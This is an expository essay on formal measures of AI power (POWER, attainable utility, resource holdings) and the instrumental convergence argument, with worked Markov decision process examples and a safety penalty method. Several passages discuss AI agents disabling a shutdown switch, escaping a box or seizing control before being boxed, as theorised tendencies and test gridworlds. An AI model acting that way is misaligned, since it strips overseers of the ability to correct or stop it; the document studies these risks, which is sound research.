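# Three formal measures of power: average optimal value, attainable utility and resource holdings

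## What a measure of power is for, and the terms needed

In research on artificial intelligence, a measure of power is a rule that assigns a number, or at least a rank, to how much power an agent has in a given situation. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a program. Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the prediction that capable agents with very different goals would nearly all try to gain power, and that people might lose theirs in the process. Proving or refuting this prediction requires a definition of power, and researchers have defined it in several ways.

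The three measures are different ways to quantify how much power an agent has in a given situation. *Average optimal value* is how well the agent could do, on average, across a wide range of possible goals; a rescaled version is called POWER. *Attainable utility* is how well the agent could achieve one specified goal from its current situation. *Resource holdings* are the amount of some tradeable good, such as money or energy, that the agent controls.

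Suppose an heiress is confined to a hospital bed, with eight million dollars in the bank. An engineer has no savings, but she is healthy, speaks four languages and could find work in a dozen countries. A historian has little money and few talents, and wants only to read the papers in one locked archive, to which she holds the key. The heiress ranks highest by resource holdings, the engineer probably ranks highest by average optimal value, and the historian probably ranks highest by attainable utility if each woman is judged by her own goal. Two observers could agree on every fact about these women and still rank them differently by using different measures. The measures are related, though. The heiress can pay the engineer to do things for her, and how much of her money she can turn into ability this way depends more on her surroundings than on her bank balance.

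### A small environment

Most of the formal work uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a version without goals. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The states, actions and rule together make up the environment.

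A simplified version of one of their examples has four states: a junction, a dead end, room A and room B. The agent starts at the junction and can go down into the dead end, where it stays forever, or right into room A. It can move between the two rooms in either direction, or stay in either one. It can never return to the junction, and every move always succeeds.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, for instance "go right at the junction, cross to room B, then stay". A reward function gives each state a number for how good that state is for a given goal. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for every step of delay, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. The optimal value of a state is the most discounted reward that any policy can be expected to collect from there:

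$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\ \middle|\ s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

Here R is the reward function, s the starting state, s_t the state after t steps and π a policy. 𝔼 denotes an average over any randomness in the transitions.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal is to be in room B, with reward 1 there and 0 elsewhere. An agent that starts in room B and stays there collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Each step of distance from room B multiplies this total by 0.9. If the goal is to be in the dead end instead, an agent already there collects more than an agent in room B.

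| Goal | Junction | Dead end | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be in room B | 8.1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Be in the dead end | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The discount rate can change the best policy as well as the totals. Suppose the reward is ½ in the dead end and 1 in room B. With γ at 0.9, the agent at the junction gets 8.1 by heading for room B and 4.5 by going down, so it goes right. With γ at 0.3, it gets about 0.13 for room B and 0.21 for the dead end, so it goes down, because the dead end is one step nearer. The best choice changes at γ = 0.5.

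The value of an action, or Q-value, is the same quantity with the first move fixed. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, described it in a 2021 interview with Alexander Turner as how well an agent can achieve a goal after taking a particular action in a particular state. At the junction, with room B as the goal and γ at 0.9, going right has a value of 8.1 and going down has a value of 0. Penalties on an AI system's side effects use such comparisons.

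Turner and colleagues separate what the environment contributes to a policy's value from what the goal contributes by counting visits to states. Every policy produces a tally of discounted visit counts, one for each state. Going right, crossing and then staying in room B gives a tally of 1 for the junction, 0.9 for room A and 8.1 for room B. The policy's value is the sum of each state's count multiplied by its reward. The available tallies depend on the environment alone, and the reward function only determines how much each is worth. The agent has one available tally from the dead end and three from room A, where it can stay, cross and stay, or shuttle back and forth forever (though no reward function makes shuttling the only best choice). The tallies available from a state are a simple case of an option set, meaning everything that an agent can bring about from that state.

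### The instrumental convergence thesis

A patient agent has a reason to enter the dead end only if it prefers the dead end to both rooms, and under many goals it does not. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a much more general claim of this kind, the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent values for itself, and an instrumental value is something it values as a means. Bostrom holds that attaining any of several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

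Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. An agent with a goal that reaches into the future can usually make success more likely by continuing to exist, even if it does not value its own survival. He adds that software able to copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. His last example is resource acquisition. With mature technology, an agent could use matter and energy for almost any goal. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep spending resources to check that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them. But an agent without the technology to turn raw matter into something useful may be better off not acquiring it, and an agent that arrives late may find that rivals already hold everything within reach.

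The word "power" plays little part in that argument. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that later writers treated power as a convergent goal, and that survival, resources and information all fit under it because each adds to what an agent can do. This makes the term very broad. Tarsney informally describes power as the ability to influence outcomes in the world, then finds several ways to make this precise, which differ from one another.

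### Power as an ability

Political theorists have long disagreed about what "power" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) separates power over others from power to do things. Robert Dahl's definition is of the first kind: A has power over B to the extent that A can make B act in ways B otherwise would not. Thomas Hobbes's is of the second, since he defined power as a person's present means to some future good. Hanna Pitkin also takes the second view, citing the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". Steven Lukes, who came to this view late, adds that power is a potentiality that may never be exercised. Philosophers call this the dispositional view. An heiress has the power to buy a house even if she never buys one, just as a vase is fragile even if nobody drops it.

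Turner and colleagues adopt the dispositional view, defining power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. On the AXRP podcast, Turner cited the same evidence from the French word *pouvoir*. In their formalism, a reward function represents a goal, and its optimal value represents the ability to achieve that goal.

*A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines agents' power over an outcome as the extent to which they can voluntarily determine whether it happens. Brian Barry drew a similar distinction between power and luck, which Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss at length in *Power and Luck*. For Barry, power is the ability to shift outcomes toward what one wants and away from what would have happened anyway, and luck is the probability of getting what one wants without trying. If Mexico's interests happen to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, that makes Mexico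 luckier but not more powerful.

An agent in the dead end whose goal is to be there has an optimal value of 10, as high as any in the table, though nothing it does affects the outcome. By Barry's definitions, this is pure luck. Optimal value for a single goal therefore combines what the agent can bring about with what it would get anyway, and so does attainable utility. Averaging over many goals reduces the effect of luck but does not remove it.

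How much this matters depends on whether power can be distinguished from luck, which Lukes and Haglund doubt. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, described capitalists as "systematically lucky" because society is arranged so that they often get the policies they want without having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain governments by carrying on business as usual, and that this is power whether or not anyone is trying to exercise it. They think every definition of power reflects some moral and political viewpoint. That seems overstated for a program in a four-state environment, but it is a fair warning about any measure that someone later applies to people.

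Peter Morriss called reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that this is no fallacy if resources are measured relationally, since the power of money depends on how it is distributed. A million dollars gives its owner less power in a town of billionaires. Iris Marion Young makes a more fundamental objection, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that power is a relation and so cannot be something people own in larger or smaller amounts. Young had social domination in mind, and her objection probably applies more to counting an agent's influence over people than to counting its energy supply.

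All three measures describe power to do things. In an environment with a single agent, other people are represented only in the rule that determines the next state, so a gain for the agent need not be a loss for anyone else. Filan gave Turner the example of someone who invents the computer and sells copies, which lets both buyer and seller do more than before. Conclusions about power over humans therefore require further assumptions about the environment.

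### Two arguments that need a measure

To argue from optimal behavior to power, Turner and colleagues replace "highly intelligent agent" with an agent that follows an optimal policy, and "most goals" with most reward functions. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which something can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available, and that doing so also leads to higher POWER. In the junction, suppose the rewards of the dead end and the two rooms are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so a sufficiently patient agent goes right in about two cases out of three. Exchanging the rewards of the dead end and room B turns a goal that favored the dead end into one that favors going right. This is a tendency across goals, and some goals still send the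 agent down. Turner told AXRP that the paper by itself should not much change anyone's estimate of real-world risk, because it deals with optimal policies and with agents that observe the whole state.

The other argument is based on avoiding needless losses. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* repeats an example from Steve Omohundro about a traveler who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. The traveler keeps paying for taxis and ends up back at the start. An agent is exploitable if it will accept a series of trades like this, losing some resource and gaining nothing. According to this argument, sufficiently capable agents would not be exploitable, so they would be coherent, meaning that they would choose as if they maximized one consistent utility function. Such agents are likely to want power and resources.

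Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* denies the argument's first premise, that theorems show every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when a better one is available. Bostrom had a more practical doubt, which was that an agent loses little by having incoherent beliefs if it expects to meet no clever bookmakers or refuses to bet. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximization throughout his analysis but doubts that the threat of sure losses justifies it.

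### How the choice of measure affects the conclusion

Both arguments lead to roughly the same conclusion, that capable agents will seek power, but they use different quantities. The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern average optimal value. Nothing in the four-state environment represents money or energy, so the results about the junction do not yet show anything about acquiring them. To prove a result about money, a researcher would have to include the amount of money in the description of each state and then show that states with more of it have higher POWER. That second step is a claim about convertibility, the degree to which a resource can be exchanged for whatever a goal requires.

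The premises of the argument from losses are about an agent not wasting a resource, but the conclusion is about the agent gathering more of it. A monk who owns one bowl and never trades in circles is safe from exploitation, yet he accumulates nothing. The argument therefore needs a further premise about what the agent wants or what the resource is good for.

A definition can also make it trivially true that agents have reason to want power. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who says that if "power" just means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition and the thesis is uninteresting. Attainable utility for the agent's own goal comes close to that definition. An optimal agent picks the action with the highest value for its goal, so it protects its ability to achieve that goal, but this tells an observer who doesn't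 know the goal very little about what the agent will do. Tarsney concludes that a measure meant for predicting behavior without knowing agents' final goals cannot depend on those goals. Resource holdings meet this requirement, since an observer can count them without knowing what they are for. But the claim that agents will seek resources may be false, as it would be for the heiress if nothing within reach of her bed were for sale.

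## Power as average optimal value

To compute average optimal value, Turner and colleagues draw a reward function at random from a probability distribution 𝒟, find its optimal value from the agent's current state, and average over all the possible draws:

$$V^*_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right]$$

Options raise the average because the agent learns its goal before it acts, so it can follow a different policy for each reward function drawn. If it had to commit to one policy before learning its goal, and every state's reward came from the same distribution, having two rooms to choose from would be worth no more than having one. Turner's informal account of the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes the calculation as judging a state from behind a "veil of ignorance" about the reward function.

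In the earlier example with the junction, the dead end and the two rooms, suppose γ is 0.9 and each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in the dead end collects the same reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the average optimal value is 1/2 × 10 = 5. An agent in room B collects room B's reward once and can then stay in whichever room has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws is 2/3 on average, so the average optimal value is 1/2 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5.

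### From average optimal value to POWER

The order of those two numbers is sensible, but average optimal value has two faults as a measure of power. The first is that it includes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. If we add a hot spring where the reward is always 10 and the only way out leads to the dead end, its average optimal value is 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. That is more than twice the value of room B, although an agent in the spring has no choices to make.

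The other fault is that the total grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. The discounted visit counts of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. The average optimal value of the dead end therefore rises from 5 to 500, and the agent still can't leave. Turner and colleagues correct both faults in their definition of POWER:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

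Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state and leaves the reward from the next step onward. The visit counts for those later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore an average reward per future step, with more weight on the nearer steps, and if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. Room B has a POWER of (0.1/0.9) × (6.5 − 0.5) = 2/3, and the dead end has (0.1/0.9) × (5 − 0.5) = 1/2. The hot spring, which leads to the dead end, also has 1/2. POWER has a finite limit as γ approaches 1, so it can also be defined at γ = 1, for a perfectly patient agent.

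The 1/2 that an agent gets in the dead end is still luck in Barry's sense. With independent uniform rewards, this luck barely distorts the ranking, because an agent that ignored its goal would average 1/2 anywhere.

### Worked values

Turner and colleagues also work out a case between no choice and a free choice. Imagine a cabin with a balcony. The agent can stay in the cabin for as long as it likes, but whenever it steps onto the balcony it has to come straight back. If the cabin has the higher reward, the agent stays inside. If the balcony does, the best it can do is go back and forth, which puts a weight of 1/(1 + γ) on the balcony's reward and γ/(1 + γ) on the cabin's. Either way, the agent gets the larger of the two rewards plus γ times the cabin's reward, all divided by 1 + γ. The larger reward is 2/3 on average and the cabin's is 1/2, so the POWER of the cabin is

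$$\frac{\tfrac23+\tfrac12\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

| State | What the agent can choose | γ near 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cabin | to stay, or to keep visiting the balcony | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Room A or B | either room, for good | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Junction | the dead end or the rooms | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Patience lowers the cabin's POWER and raises the junction's. A very impatient agent in the cabin cares only about the next step, and for one step the balcony is as good as a room. At the junction, an impatient agent compares the dead end with room A, while a patient one can also count on reaching room B. In an example from Turner's informal account, one roommate chooses today's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they will live next year. The first roommate has more POWER than the second when γ is near 0 and less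 when γ is near 1.

Suppose γ = 1 and the agent can reach n states in which it could remain forever, with independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent is perfectly patient, so it goes to the best of these states and ignores what it collects on the way. The chance that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ, so the largest is n/(n + 1) on average. One end state therefore gives an average optimal value of 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and ninety-nine give 0.99. A second option adds 1/6, but a hundredth adds only about 0.0001, so among states with many options the ranking is easier to interpret than the size of the differences.

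Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, again for rewards between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent's POWER therefore changes noticeably only when something happens that it can't quickly undo.

A perfectly patient agent can't expect to increase its POWER, because whatever it could reach after a move, it could already reach before, and the delay doesn't reduce the value of getting there. A lucky outcome may leave it with more POWER than it had, but the average over all outcomes is never higher than its starting POWER. Rob Miles raised a version of this after a talk that Turner gave in 2020 and posted under the username TurnTrout. Miles asked whether an AI shut in a box that has thought of a good plan for getting out already has the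 power it would have outside. Turner called this the big issue with defining power by optimal value.

Partly for this reason, Turner and colleagues define POWER-seeking by comparing actions: one action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. For a patient agent, this often means losing less POWER than it would have lost by acting differently. In his informal account, Turner asks whether a clown who steals millions from gangsters and then burns the money has gained power. He answers that the clown sought POWER by stealing the money, then threw that POWER away by burning it.

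### Which goals go into the average

So far, each state's reward has been drawn independently from the same distribution, which treats every state alike. Turner doesn't expect rewards in real tasks to be distributed this way. Other distributions can reverse the ranking. If 𝒟 contains only the goal of being in the dead end, the dead end has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and the rooms have 0. A listener at the 2020 talk objected that power seems to appear only under a particular measure over goals, and that it would vanish for goals that "really like not being able to do things". Turner replied that independent, identically distributed rewards are neutral enough.

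The published paper has a better reply, which works for any starting distribution. Turner and colleagues define the orbit of a reward function as the set of all functions that result from shuffling its rewards among the states. The orbit of a distribution is the set of all distributions that result from shuffling every reward function in it in the same way.

In the four-state environment, the goal of being in the dead end has an orbit with four members, one for each state that could hold the reward. The dead end has more POWER than room B when the reward is in the dead end, and room B has more when the reward is in room A or room B. They tie at 0 when the reward is at the junction, since neither state leads there. Room B therefore has more POWER for two members of the orbit and the dead end for only one, even though the original goal is the one that gives the dead end more.

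Turner and colleagues then say that one state has at least as much POWER as another for *most* distributions if the following holds for every distribution 𝒟, where s and s′ are the two states:

$$\#\{\mathcal D'\in\text{orbit of }\mathcal D:\ \text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s,\gamma)>\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s',\gamma)\}\ \ge\ \#\{\mathcal D'\in\text{orbit of }\mathcal D:\ \text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s,\gamma)<\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s',\gamma)\}$$

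This provably holds whenever the visit tallies available from s include a copy of those available from s′, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every tally available from s′ into one available from s. The copy can leave out tallies that are never the only best choice. Swapping the dead end with room B turns "stay in the dead end forever" into "stay in room B forever", which an agent in room B can do. The same swap turns each distribution that favors the dead end into a different one that favors room B, so at least as many distributions favor room B as favor the dead end.

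This "most" is weaker than the everyday word because an even split is enough. Each of two identical dead ends therefore has at least as much POWER as the other for most distributions. The comparisons also hold only in pairs. The dead end may have less POWER than the cabin for most distributions, and the cabin may have less than room B for most, without the whole order holding for most, because the two majorities can consist of different distributions.

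Counting also gives every shuffle equal weight, which the mathematics doesn't require. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit are more likely than others to be the goal of a real system, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes this further with the example of a man who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values these outcomes at 1 and −100, and swapping the values would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle four different values rank some crime highest, but the longer list doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

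Thorstad's example seems right to me as an objection to reading "most" as a forecast, but it leaves POWER itself standing.

Anyone with a view about which goals are likely can use it as 𝒟 and compute the average directly, but they then have to defend that view. Counting shuffles seemed to make such a defense unnecessary.

### Perfect play

POWER uses the best possible policy for each goal, whether or not the agent could find it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy chooses the winning ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. (This assumes the winning ticket is already settled, as with a printed scratch card. If the draw comes later and is truly random, even an optimal policy rarely wins.) In his 2020 talk, Turner imagined someone facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. He said that person's average optimal value is probably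 still high, because some strange series of twitches might incapacitate anyone who saw it.

To deal with such cases, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy with a function, pol, that takes a goal and returns the policy the agent would actually follow for it:

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

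An example is an environment with a vast number of actions and five end states. At the start, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to end state 1 and half to end state 2. On the right, one action leads to end state 3, another leads to end state 4, and all the rest lead to end state 5. An agent that learns by trial and error will soon find 1, 2 and 5, but will almost certainly never find 3 or 4.

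With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the agent's suboptimal POWER at the start rises in three stages. When it knows nothing, it acts at random whatever its goal is, and averages 1/2. When it can find its way to end states 1, 2 and 5, it gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. When it knows everything, it gets the best of five, which averages 5/6. The agent gains this power by learning, without moving, which ordinary POWER can't represent. Learning also changes which direction is better. At the middle stage, left is better because it offers two usable end states (2/3) and right offers only one (1/2). With full knowledge, right is better because it offers three (3/4).

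This version fits ordinary judgments much better, but someone has to specify pol. Daniel Filan pointed out at the talk that a network trained to play one Atari game is not obviously a function that accepts other goals. Turner defended the idea as a useful abstraction. Ben Pace asked how to tell which plans a human or an AI could find. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or search time, but said he had no clean answer yet. In May 2023 he added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post about how large a share of each orbit agrees. The note called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", partly because real policies are not optimal.

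### How finely to divide the states

Suppose the dead end has three corners, each recorded as a separate state, and the agent can move freely between them. POWER in the dead end rises from 1/2 to 3/4, above the 2/3 in the rooms, even though only the description has changed. The extra states raise POWER because the agent can choose among them. If chance moved it from corner to corner, its POWER would still be 1/2.

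Turner once accepted this objection but rejects it in *MDPs are not subjective*. He argues that the task's dynamics and the agent's design together determine the states. For example, an agent that plays Pac-Man might receive the game screen as its state and send back button presses. Saying that death by the red ghost is 5 googolplex different states makes a false claim about how the designers encoded the game. Turner agrees that if the claim were true and reward functions could assign different rewards to all those deaths, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately.

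Filan's question about Pac-Man on AXRP is a good test of this reply. It compares two versions of the game that play identically, but one ends on a screen that reads only "game over" and the other also shows the final score. If every game eventually ends, the first version has one end state, so a perfectly patient agent has a POWER of 1/2 both at the start and with a ghost about to eat it. In the second version, a player can reach many final screens while alive but only one after dying. Turner conceded that with a single final screen, optimal policies that maximize average reward need not prefer staying alive. He suggested looking at agents with γ slightly below 1, for which the states before the end still matter.

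Turner's reply therefore answers the charge that anyone can give POWER whatever value they like, but it doesn't explain why an agent's power should depend on what a game prints on its last screen. *MDPs are not subjective* quotes another problem case, in which a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no two histories lead to the same state, and every state has equally many futures branching from it. In the four-state environment, two buttons that do nothing in the dead end would produce as many different blogs as two that move the agent between rooms. With independent, identically distributed rewards, all the states would have the same POWER.

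Dividing every outcome equally finely distorts the comparison less. If the dead end and both rooms each become two states that the agent can choose between, the dead end's power rises to 2/3 and the rooms' to 4/5, so the rooms still rank higher. Turner makes a similar point about optimal choices in *The More Power At Stake*. A commenter there replied that people and agents rarely describe everything in equal detail, and Turner agreed. The part of the world that an agent models closely would then outweigh the part it models vaguely.

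Thorstad uses uneven division to pose a dilemma, replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. With 99 states, Dreamland has a POWER of 0.99 under independent uniform rewards. If most agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If sophisticated agents would see that the states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, which undermines the argument that they would avoid shutdown.

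With his remark about the googolplex deaths, Turner in effect accepts the first half of the dilemma. How much safety Dreamland would add depends on whether the agent's goals distinguish one kind of sheep-counting from another. A goal about paperclips in the outside world gives every Dreamland state the same reward, so having 99 of them to choose from is no better than having one. If 𝒟 contains only goals like this, Dreamland has no more POWER than a single shutdown state. The same fix works for the corners and the blog. Giving states independent rewards assumes that an agent might care about every recorded difference between them, so dividing the states differently is partly a hidden change in the distribution of goals.

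This repair does not work for claims about "most" reward functions, because shuffling a reward function that treats the three corners alike produces others that treat them differently, and all of these count equally. Turner lists this among the limitations in *The More Power At Stake*, noting that the shuffled versions of a goal "may not even be practically expressible" in the terms designers use.

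Information-theoretic empowerment, an older measure, is how much an agent's actions can affect what it observes a fixed number of steps later, without reference to any goal. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach at that step, so it also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment can alternate between values as the number of steps changes between odd and even. They also say it can give two states the same score when only one of them lets the agent choose its intermediate and later states independently, a difference that POWER reflects.

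## Power as attainable utility

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses the term "attainable utility" for the optimal value of a single reward function. The values 8.1, 0, 9 and 10 computed earlier for the goal of being in room B are therefore attainable utilities, one for each starting state. They show a difference that POWER loses by averaging over goals. Rooms A and B have the same POWER, but an agent whose only goal is to be in room B is better placed in one than in the other.

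Optimal value assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. The version that TurnTrout posted in 2018 does without states. A goal there is a function u that gives a score between 0 and 1 to a history, meaning a record of the agent's actions and observations. The attainable utility of u after an action a is the score the agent can expect once it has taken m more actions, if it chooses each of them as well as possible for u:

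$$Q_u^{\,m}(h,a)=\sum_{o}p(o\mid h,a)\;\max_{a'}\,Q_u^{\,m-1}(hao,\,a')$$

$$Q_u^{\,0}(h,a)=\sum_{o}p(o\mid h,a)\;u(hao)$$

Here h is the history so far, o is the observation that follows action a, and hao is the history with both added. p is the agent's estimate of each observation's probability, and u scores only the part of the history that begins with the action under evaluation. The first formula averages over the possible observations, and "max" means that the agent takes the best next action, a′, after each one. The calculation repeats with one fewer action each time until none are left, and then the second formula applies the score.

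Suppose a safe has two possible codes, equally likely as far as the agent knows, and the agent has time for two actions. If it first reads a note with the code on it, the attainable utility of opening the safe is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. If it first stares at the wall, it has to guess the code, and the attainable utility is ½. Shutdown is simple to represent in this version because the agent observes nothing afterward and a blank history scores 0 under every goal, so all its attainable utilities fall to 0.

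Turner compared utility to the dollars someone has, and attainable utility to the extra dollars they could get within a year by acting optimally. Resource holdings are like the dollars someone already has. Being confined to bed doesn't change the heiress's bank balance, but it may greatly affect how much she could earn.

### Whose goal and whose abilities

Attainable utility is measured for a particular agent and a particular goal. Suppose a historian has the key to a locked archive and an heiress has a fortune. If the goal is to read the papers in the archive, the historian's attainable utility is higher, unless she would sell the heiress the key. If the goal is to buy a house, the heiress's is higher. The comparison holds even if neither woman wants these things.

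Turner uses the term "attainable utility landscape" for the attainable utilities of many different goals taken together. One agent's action can shift many of these attainable utilities at once, both for that agent and for others. A traveler who buys the last seat on a flight to Lisbon becomes more able to get there tonight, and the next person in the queue becomes less able to. Natural events can also shift the landscape. If the sea covers a forest, survival becomes harder for the deer and easier for the fish. Turner distinguishes events that matter to agents with almost any goal, such as an asteroid strike, from events that matter only to agents with particular goals.

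For a single agent in a finite environment without randomness, Turner proved that the attainable utility landscape contains the same information as the map of the environment. In the four-state environment, when the goal is to be in room B, attainable utility is 10 in room B, 9 in a state one step away, 8.1 in a state two steps away, and 0 in a state that does not lead there. Four such lists of values, one for each state as the goal, are enough to reconstruct every passage between states. The POWER values of the four states are not enough, because the two rooms have the same value.

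### The preservation penalty

*Conservative Agency* considers a factory robot whose designers may give it the wrong reward function and correct the mistake later. The correction is no use if the robot has already broken the equipment. The designers don't know the correct reward function in advance, but breaking the equipment interferes with a great many goals, and the correct one is probably among them. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve a varied set of goals may therefore preserve its ability to achieve the right one.

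This is the idea behind attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a chosen set of auxiliary goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the agent's adjusted reward as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

R is the reward for the task, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i after action a. ∅ is the "no-op", which means doing nothing for one step. The designers choose λ, the weight on the penalty.

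An agent in room A, again with γ at 0.9, can stay, which is the no-op, or cross to room B. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of ⅓ for each step in room A, and the other gives ⅓ for each step in room B. If the agent stays for one step, its attainable utility is about 3.33 for the first goal and 2.7 for the second. If it crosses, these become about 3.03 and 3.0. Crossing therefore lowers attainable utility by 0.3 for the first goal and raises it by 0.3 for the second. The formula averages the absolute values of these changes, so the penalty term is 0.3, even though the changes themselves average to 0. Crossing reduces the agent's reward by 0.3λ.

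The penalty therefore measures how much the agent's abilities change, whichever way they go. Measuring a gain requires a separate, signed quantity:

$$G(s,a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right]$$

A penalty term of 0.3 is compatible with any G from −0.3 to 0.3. An observer who knows only that an agent incurred a large penalty can't tell whether it became more able, became less able or swapped some abilities for others.

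The penalty also depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. If both auxiliary goals gave a reward of 1 per step, the penalty term would be 0.9 for the same move. *Conservative Agency* corrects for this by dividing the total change by the total attainable utility of doing nothing. In the example, that is 0.6 divided by 6.03, or about 0.1, and tripling all the auxiliary rewards doesn't change it.

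### The relation to POWER

POWER averages attainable utilities and discards which goals gained. The signed quantity G does the same for a change. Suppose G averages over a whole distribution of reward functions 𝒟 instead of a short list, and every state's reward comes from the same distribution. The reward for the present state then cancels, and what remains is the change in POWER, multiplied by a constant:

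$$G(s,a)=\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s')\mid a\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s')\mid\varnothing\right]\Big)$$

Here s′ is the next state. For the move from room A to room B, G is 0 because both rooms have a POWER of ⅔.

A footnote in Turner's post *Attainable Utility Preservation* shows that the penalty is at least as large as the expected change in the agent's power compared with doing nothing, because the absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values. Any action that greatly changes POWER must therefore incur a large penalty, provided the penalty averages over the whole distribution. A penalty based on only a handful of auxiliary goals might miss the change. An action can also incur a penalty without changing POWER, as crossing between the rooms does.

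### Why gains count as well as losses

One reader of TurnTrout's 2018 post asked why accidentally helping a goal should be as bad as accidentally hurting it. The main reason is that an agent penalized only for losses could avoid shutdown without penalty. Suppose someone will switch the agent off if it does nothing. Its attainable utilities after doing nothing are then close to 0, and disabling the switch raises nearly all of them. A penalty on absolute change counts these gains and is therefore very large, while a penalty on losses alone leaves them out. Another reader described an agent that could seize control before humans put it in a box, and asked whether seizing control or being boxed would bring the larger penalty. TurnTrout answered that seizing control would, because the comparison is with what happens if the agent does nothing.

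A harder problem, raised in a further comment, is that a button that stops the agent could be either a supervisor's instruction, which the agent should respect, or just an obstacle, which it should remove. The attainable utilities, and therefore the penalty, can be identical in both cases. To act correctly, the agent would need to know who put the button there and why.

### The gridworld experiments

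Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested the method in five gridworlds, which are small maps where the agent can move in four directions or wait. In "Options", taking the direct route to the goal irreversibly pushes a crate into a corner. In "Damage", the direct route runs into a human. In "Correction", the agent will shut off within two steps unless it disables a switch. "Offset" rewards the agent for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, to test whether it then puts the vase back. In "Interference", a pallet is moving toward a human, and the agent should leave the pallet alone.

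The researchers used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. They set γ to 0.996 and λ to 0.67. One agent learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. The other agents with a penalty had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead. The comparison also included relative reachability, an older method that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach.

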